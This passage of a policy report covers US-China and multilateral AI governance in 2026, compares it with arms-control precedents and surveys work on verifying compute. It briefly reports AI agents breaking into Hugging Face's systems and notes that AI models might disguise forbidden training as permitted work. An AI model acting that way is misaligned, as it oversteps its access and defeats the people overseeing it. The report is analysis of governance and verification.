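The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. Track-two dialogue may have contributed, because experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and from Tsinghua had been discussing military AI since 2019. But neither government had wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so both gave up very little.

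### One week in September

During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. The incident came up repeatedly in September, when the UN General Assembly and Xi's visit to Washington fell in the same week.

- 19 and 20 September: Bessent pressed Chinese officials to agree to a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that he concentrated on it in the talks before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that those talks were part of the two countries' trade consultations.
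- 21 September: The UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" and referred to the summer incident. The same day, 22 leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.
- 22 September: António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his last address to world leaders. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.
- 23 September: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, urged the Security Council to support common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Xi began his visit to Washington.
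- 25 and 26 September: The White House and then the Chinese government announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue.

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, covers the New York events except the trade talks.

Norway and Finland led the 21 September call. Its signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests. Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should consider creating an institution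 that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The leaders said they were responding to recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and into real computer systems, and to warnings from "leading scientists and executives". Two of their requests, on shared incident reports and on thresholds that bring states together, closely resemble proposals the scientists made in Venice two years earlier. Nobody has published the drafting history, so the resemblance does not prove that the scientists influenced the requests. Most likely, scientists supplied the ideas and the incident gave politicians a reason to adopt them that week. If so, an academic alliance changed what a large group of middle powers asks for.

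Any effect of the call on Washington or Beijing is much harder to find. Bessent was already negotiating the incident channel the weekend before the call appeared, so the call cannot have put the channel on the agenda. Finnish or Norwegian diplomats might have raised the idea privately earlier, but no public evidence shows that they did. Trump's speech the day after the call appeared suggests that it did not persuade him.

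The signatories also made no threats. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the call but wanted countries to license AI developers, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous research, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Market exclusion is the middle powers' main source of leverage. A company might refuse a request from Norway or Kenya, but it would be more reluctant to lose the German, Canadian and Australian markets together. But those governments would lose access to the best models, which is probably why the call does not mention exclusion.

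### The incident channel

The American and Chinese announcements on AI are nearly identical. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Each government promises a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next round due in November, and a "communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

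Neither text defines an incident. Bessent has said each government should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

The summer incident probably mattered more for the incident channel than for the dialogue, which already existed. The reports from May do not mention such a channel, and the dangerous incident had just shown why one might be useful. The leading executives may also have helped. They had been calling for a slower pace for weeks, and Amodei's plan included an understanding with authoritarian governments. But Trump was still dismissing the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI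 ‘comm channel’* (2026). He also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

Trade bargaining explains why the two governments were ready to agree on something. Besides AI, their announcements covered lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and two giant pandas for the zoo in Atlanta. The American announcement also included a Chinese promise to import at least 10 million tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the visit produced no major breakthroughs. Leaders who want to show results from such a visit have a reason to include an AI agreement that requires little of them.

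Alliances probably influenced the channel less than any of these. Some experts had argued for something like it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has worked for years on ways for rival governments to communicate in a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written by three of its staff, calls for Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. But the idea of a hotline dates from the Cuban missile crisis, and Bessent could have thought of it without these experts.

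The channel is also weak evidence that either government would accept limits. In both games described earlier, two racing states can still gain from warning each other about accidents. A warning might stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. Neither has to slow down, and neither learns whether the other is slowing down, so the channel does little to build the trust that an assurance game requires. Using the channel would become harder later, when a government has to decide whether to tell its rival about an embarrassing failure. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, is more hopeful and told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable. He could be right, because officials who handle small incidents together would at least find out whether the other side tells the truth.

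### The Paris declaration

On 9 November the governments of France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a declaration in Paris, along with ten companies and four civil society organisations. All of these governments except France had backed the September call. The other fifteen countries behind that call had not signed the declaration, which remains open to new signatories. The companies that signed included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The governments of the United States, China and Britain did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, Amazon, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese company.

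In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also promised to publish the "non-sensitive" results of their evaluations in a standard format, put testing methods in a shared public repository, and obey strict safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The last promise is not very demanding for American developers, because Washington has set few such standards.

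Outsiders had a better position in Paris than in New Delhi. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, signed the declaration alongside presidents and chief executives, as did SaferAI, a group that rates companies' safety practices. The declaration also lists the September call among the work it builds on. Alliances have a stronger claim to have shaped this text than any other in 2026, though France wanted to lead on AI and had hosted a summit the year before. The companies also stood to gain, because a developer that sells in many countries would prefer one set of tests to twenty and, unless someone checks, can decide for itself which results are too sensitive to publish.

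The declaration reaches the third step on this report's scale, acceptance of a procedure. It does not create the international body that the 400 scientists requested in October. It also cannot reassure the American and Chinese governments about each other's countries as long as neither government and no Chinese company takes part.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Bessent had announced beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he told the American television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached a more important agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

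Bessent described this agreement in two ways that would have different effects. In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would bar a drone from choosing its own target. In the other, AI may not act alone in "major military actions". A general who ordered an attack by a thousand autonomous drones would satisfy the second version but not the first. The interview is in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

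*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account from Xinhua, reports that Xi wants the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump only includes "super intelligence" in a list of areas for cooperation, after farm products and energy. The account does not mention a military agreement. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports a further agreement on basic safety rules, but nothing in Xinhua's account supports this.

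| Subject | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | White House text, September | Government text, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House text, September | Government text, September |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Not in the September text or Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Only Xi's general remark about human control |

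Only the first two rows are agreements that both governments have put in writing. The Chinese government may well have agreed to the fourth in private. If so, it could easily confirm this, as it confirmed the nuclear agreement in 2024. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. By then, American diplomats had spent the week in Geneva opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

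China called for AI to remain under human control in an official initiative of October 2023, the month of the first International Dialogue on AI Safety and well before any of the four appeals. Xi's words in Shenzhen were much like the appeals of campaigners, who have sought human control of weapons since 2013. The American position had changed less than Bessent's announcement suggests, since US policy already required human judgement over the use of force. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

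The US government's actions that week are more informative than the leaders' statements. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the controls among the disputes the meeting left unresolved. Bessent defended them on CNBC and argued that the best protection against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

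The US government has less need for an agreement in which both countries slow down if it can slow China with export controls. The Chinese government has less reason to accept limits while it is trying to catch up, because they might fix the American lead in place. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could all strain the improved relationship. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle the tariff cuts and decide whether to extend their trade truce.

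## How far do the historical cases carry over to frontier AI?

People who want limits on AI often cite the nuclear test ban, the landmine treaty or the Montreal Protocol as evidence that governments will sometimes give up something dangerous. The table compares these agreements and the ABM Treaty with frontier AI. The last column shows the number of years between an early, widely noticed warning and the first binding international rule.

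| | Expert agreement | Visible harm | Cost of restraint | Available substitutes | Ease of verification | Decisive actors | Years from warning to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test ban** | Divided | Sick fishermen, fallout in children's teeth | Low | Underground tests | Easy | 3 governments | 9 (1954–1963) |
| **ABM Treaty** | Broad in the US, later in the USSR | None | Fairly low | Offensive missiles | Fairly easy, by satellite | 2 governments | 15 (1957–1972) |
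| **Landmines** | Broad on the injuries, less so on military value | Maimed civilians | Low, except for states that fear invasion | Other weapons, in part | Hard | No single one | 5 (1992–1997) |
| **Ozone** | Broad, but not on the cause of the Antarctic hole | The hole itself, but few identifiable victims | Moderate | Yes, within a few years | Fairly easy | The US, the European Community and a few companies | 13 (1974–1987) |
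| **Frontier AI** | Divided on loss of control | Minor incidents | Very high | Existing models, in part | Feasible for large sites, hard for small ones | 2 governments and a handful of companies | No rule after 3 (since 2023) |

All four older efforts ended in a treaty, so they make success look easier than it is. Plans for international control of the atomic bomb failed, and the Kyoto Protocol never bound the United States. Choosing when each effort began also involves some judgement. Mines had maimed civilians for decades before the landmine campaign began in 1992. The count for AI starts with the pause letter of 2023, but starting with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would make it 12 years.

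### The entries for AI

AI researchers disagree about the worst dangers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) cites surveys in which substantial minorities of researchers saw a real chance of extremely bad outcomes, including human extinction. That is enough to worry a minister, but a government that wants to continue developing AI can still find respected experts who agree with it. The Montreal Protocol suggests that complete agreement among experts may not be necessary for states to cooperate.

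Frontier AI has caused little harm so far. The attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 injured nobody, and newspapers had no images comparable to those of a crew of sick fishermen.

Restraint on AI would be expensive. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026 alone. American officials expected the Montreal Protocol to cost their country $21 billion in total, or a little over $60 billion at today's prices. The two figures measure different things, because much of the new equipment would still earn money if companies stopped training larger models. But they suggest that much more business is at stake with AI, even before counting its military value.

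Existing models are a partial substitute for new ones. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes limits that would forbid very large training runs but let people keep using existing models. The test ban similarly let weapons laboratories continue testing underground. Access to existing models would be much less satisfactory to a general who fears a rival's next model than to a hospital that is happy with its current one.

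The small number of decisive actors is one of the more favorable points of comparison for AI. The United States and China lead in AI and are also the two most powerful states, so Barnett thinks an agreement between them could bring in their allies. This would become harder if more countries learned to build frontier models or fewer aligned themselves with Washington or Beijing.

### What makes AI harder

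The landmine treaty mainly concerned defence ministries and the CFC treaty mainly concerned industry, but AI matters to both. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker. A limit on military AI would therefore restrict civilian AI too, which Dasdan considers the most important barrier to an agreement.

Software is also easy to copy. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the other side destroy a missile and know that it had one fewer. Barnett points out that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and an honest government would have no way to prove that it had deleted them all. A limit is therefore much easier to enforce before a dangerous model exists, especially since training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips and running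 it takes only a few.

A late agreement could achieve less for AI than it did for CFCs. The ozone layer began to recover after countries stopped making CFCs, but if countries stopped training AI after someone had released a dangerous model, people could still use that model.

Private companies hold most of the expertise in frontier AI. Governments owned the laboratories that built the bomb, and atmospheric scientists could measure the ozone layer without DuPont's permission. Academics cannot examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them, so an academic alliance may have to rely on companies for the evidence it uses against them. Public money does little to change this. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act.

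AI capabilities also change faster than governments usually write treaties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow roughly a thousandfold in the five years the landmine campaign took to win its treaty. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU can change this threshold, but the Act has no formula for doing so. The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent, because governments tightened it within three years.

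### What may make AI easier

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If governments could not track new chips, they could in the worst case stop their production.

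This gives some middle powers more leverage than they have as customers for AI. The Netherlands could do more to slow frontier AI by controlling ASML's exports than by refusing to buy AI products. But the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would find it hard to use this leverage against the United States, which they all depend on for their defence.

Frontier AI also depends on skilled people. Barnett thinks so few researchers can advance it that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project unnoticed. Insiders and exiles have exposed secret weapons programmes before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how defectors revealed that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons, which the treaty banning them had failed to detect. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear programme, and international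 inspectors then confirmed the violations. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) accordingly lists whistleblower protection as one way to verify what AI developers do.

This advantage may not last, because the leading companies are trying to build AI systems that can do the research themselves. If they succeed, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer people will be able to expose it.

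Dasdan argues that the country that wins the AI race would face the same risk of losing control as everyone else, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that rivals could soon copy or steal the winning technology. If leaders believed this, they would be in an assurance game and could gain from mutual restraint. Dasdan admits it is doubtful that leaders take the risk into account. The risk of losing control is also harder to prove than the danger from nuclear fallout, which scientists could measure in milk and teeth.

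### Two assessments of the precedents

Dasdan compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in eight respects: strategic value, the overlap of military and economic motives, how easily civilian uses can be separated from military ones, verification, damage to reputation, substitutes, barriers to entry, and the time available. The prospects for cooperation look worse for AI in most of these respects. For example, chemical weapons carry a strong taboo and armies can use conventional weapons instead, whereas leading in AI brings prestige and AI has no substitute.

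Dasdan presents this as a personal judgement, and several parts of it are open to dispute.

- The first three respects overlap. They all reflect the fact that AI is valuable to both armies and businesses, so counting them separately makes the comparison look more one-sided.
- Dasdan finds no substitute for AI, but a limit on new models would leave existing ones in use.
- Prestige can fade. Most Americans already have fears or concerns about AI, though this has not yet made it shameful to lead the field.
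- The comparison of time scales sets the decades that past treaties took against a guess about how long governments have to control AI. Dasdan acknowledges that the two are not measured on the same basis.
- None of the eight covers the danger to the winner, although Dasdan discusses it elsewhere in the paper.

The first objection is the most serious, because removing the overlap would leave six points of comparison instead of eight. AI would still look harder to control than the weapons on most of those six.

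*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is more positive about learning from the past. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works generally acknowledge differences such as AI's speed and the role of private companies. But Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One of the works concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject a proposal that locks in one country's lead. China could object to a freeze on AI for the same reason.

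The choice of works affects Hatz's verdict. The review excludes works that make no recommendations for AI or don't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. People who think the analogy is useless have little reason to write a paper that qualifies. Some of the works also contrast today's disagreements about AI with a supposedly united response to Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union built a bomb even though governments agreed that it was terrible.

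### Can anyone check?

Disagreement over inspections kept underground explosions out of the test ban, and it could keep the most important limits on AI out of an agreement too. Research on verifying such limits is new but growing quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the problem into three tasks: making sure known data centres obey the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They assessed only the technical side, not whether governments would let inspectors in.

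At known data centres, inspectors can already watch the operator switch off the chips and then check that they stay off. But this also ends every legitimate use, so researchers are looking for ways to tell forbidden training from permitted work. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. However, the operators of those data centres were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who want to evade detection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users, or AI models themselves, might disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

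*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a November experiment on this kind of deception. Researchers recorded the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew during training, ordinary use of a model, and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, they hid periods of training inside work declared as ordinary use. An inspector would face the same problem in a building with thousands of chips and an operator who had years to prepare.

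Rivals also need measuring equipment that they both trust. Chinese officials may suspect that American-built equipment steals secrets, and American officials would have similar doubts about Chinese equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

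Hidden chips are the weakest point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some unknown. Epoch has linked 15 per cent of all the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find a site with about 10,000 powerful chips but may miss smaller ones.

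Smaller sites will become more dangerous as training methods improve. Suppose it takes 10,000 chips three months to train a dangerous model today. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, about 370 chips could do the same job after three years, and at the higher rate, three chips could do it after two. A lasting agreement would therefore probably have to restrict some research as well as chips, and inspectors would have to interview researchers or examine training data to enforce it.

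Experts disagree about how soon verification could work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that countries could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, in some cases using existing hardware. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips, are the least mature. Ansari cites estimates that such meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be ready between 2032 and 2034.

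These findings are compatible. Governments could start with declared data centres, inspectors and existing hardware, and add better instruments later. Ansari also thinks the equipment only has to make cheating detectable, which is easier than making it impossible. The hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten describe remain a problem for any agreement that depends on finding every cheat.

Chinese researchers take part in research on verification. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by 12 Chinese and Western authors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine verification through oversight, mathematical proof and technical infrastructure. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that more research and testing are needed to find arrangements both countries would accept. In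 *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove some facts to an outsider without revealing a model's weights or data. If this worked on a large scale, it would answer the Chinese government's main objection to inspections, that foreigners would learn its companies' secrets.

The 1991 START treaty is a precedent for intrusive checks. According to Wasil and colleagues, it let American and Soviet inspectors keep a constant watch outside certain missile factories and search any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Inspecting frontier AI may carry a risk that these checks did not, since an inspector could not copy a missile by looking at it.

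### Must a disaster come first?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments may accept binding international rules on AI only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging. They base this mainly on three cases.

In the 2008 financial crisis, banks failed in several major economies at once and more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared. Governments turned an existing forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on new standards for how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues give four reasons for this success: the harm hit all the major powers, officials understood how it spread, institutions already existed, and some of them had emergency powers. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

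The second case is WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks. Internationally, the attack helped clarify which targets governments considered off limits, but it produced few new rules because no institution had the authority to make them.

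COVID-19 did far more damage than the financial crisis but led to less international cooperation. Governments recorded more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of the true toll are several times higher. But countries blamed one another and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce a common response. Wilkinson and colleagues find that the pandemic agreement that followed leaves out important guidance or makes it non-binding.

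Counting the Chernobyl accident, which the paper mentions only briefly, two of its four crises led to substantial international rules. The paper covers only cases in which a crisis had already happened, so they cannot show whether governments would have acted without one, and the earlier history is a better test of that.

- Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and they limited missile defences without a nuclear war.
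- The Montreal Protocol followed visible damage to the ozone layer, but no mass deaths.
- The test ban came nine years after the fallout accident at Bikini and ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, which was a near-disaster.
- The landmine treaty followed decades of injuries, with no single event to explain its timing.
- The bombing of Hiroshima did not lead to international control of the bomb, and the worst floods and heatwaves have not led to binding limits on fossil fuels.
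- The French Revolution delayed the abolition of the British slave trade, because it made conservatives afraid of reform.

A disaster is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for governments to restrain a technology. But governments that acted without one usually gave up little. Blinding lasers and Soviet missile defences had little military value, and the United States expected to gain from protecting the ozone layer even if it acted alone. Governments do not see restraint on frontier AI this way, so Wilkinson and colleagues may be right about AI even though their argument does not hold for every technology.

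The summer incident was a small test of their argument. It helped produce a channel for warnings but did not lead to limits on what companies can build. By their criteria it was a poor opportunity, because the damage was minor and the Chinese government could treat it as an American company's failure.

### What a prepared alliance can add

Governments have little time to design a policy in a crisis, so they tend to use what is ready. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that restricts hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. American officials and their partners had drafted it years before enough governments were willing to adopt it.

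Some groups have begun to do the same for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of dangerous AI. It would limit large training runs and some research, and it makes verification central because the two countries do not trust each other. Neither government is likely to accept it now, but after a serious accident, officials could at least start negotiating from an existing draft.

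Contacts between experts can be just as useful. In 1986 American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan within weeks of a proposal because they had the equipment and knew whom to ask. Chinese and American scientists who already work together on verification could similarly help investigate an AI accident. That might prevent a dispute over causes like the one that hindered cooperation on COVID-19.

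Alliances can also ask for inexpensive measures before a crisis. Barnett recommends that governments require new chips to report their location, protect whistleblowers, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. None of these measures would stop a company from building a better model, but without them, a government that wanted to act after a disaster might not know where the chips were.

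### How a crisis can speed up a race

The bombing of Hiroshima persuaded many scientists that the world needed international control, but it led Stalin to speed up his own bomb programme.

The war in Ukraine has had a similar effect on drones. Dasdan reports that Ukraine produced about 2.2 million in 2024 and that forecasts for 2025 exceeded 4.5 million. By one account, jamming and limited range defeat about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones, which gives both armies a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. By late 2025, some Ukrainian drones could pursue a target on their own once a person had selected it. In March 2026, Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners who were training AI models. Years of UN talks had not slowed these developments. Dasdan cautions that Russia and Ukraine had no agreement limiting drones, so the war does not show whether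 one would have held.

A war between the United States and China would be worse for cooperation on AI. Barnett expects that it would make even basic diplomacy impossible and increase the pressure on each side to build more powerful systems in the hope of a decisive advantage.

After an AI disaster, leaders might value mutual restraint more if they saw it as an accident that could happen to anyone, but if they saw it as an attack by the other side, they would trust that side less and become more afraid of falling behind. The first hours could matter a great deal, and the incident channel might prevent a misunderstanding. Better military crisis communications might do the same, and ABC News reports that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on them.
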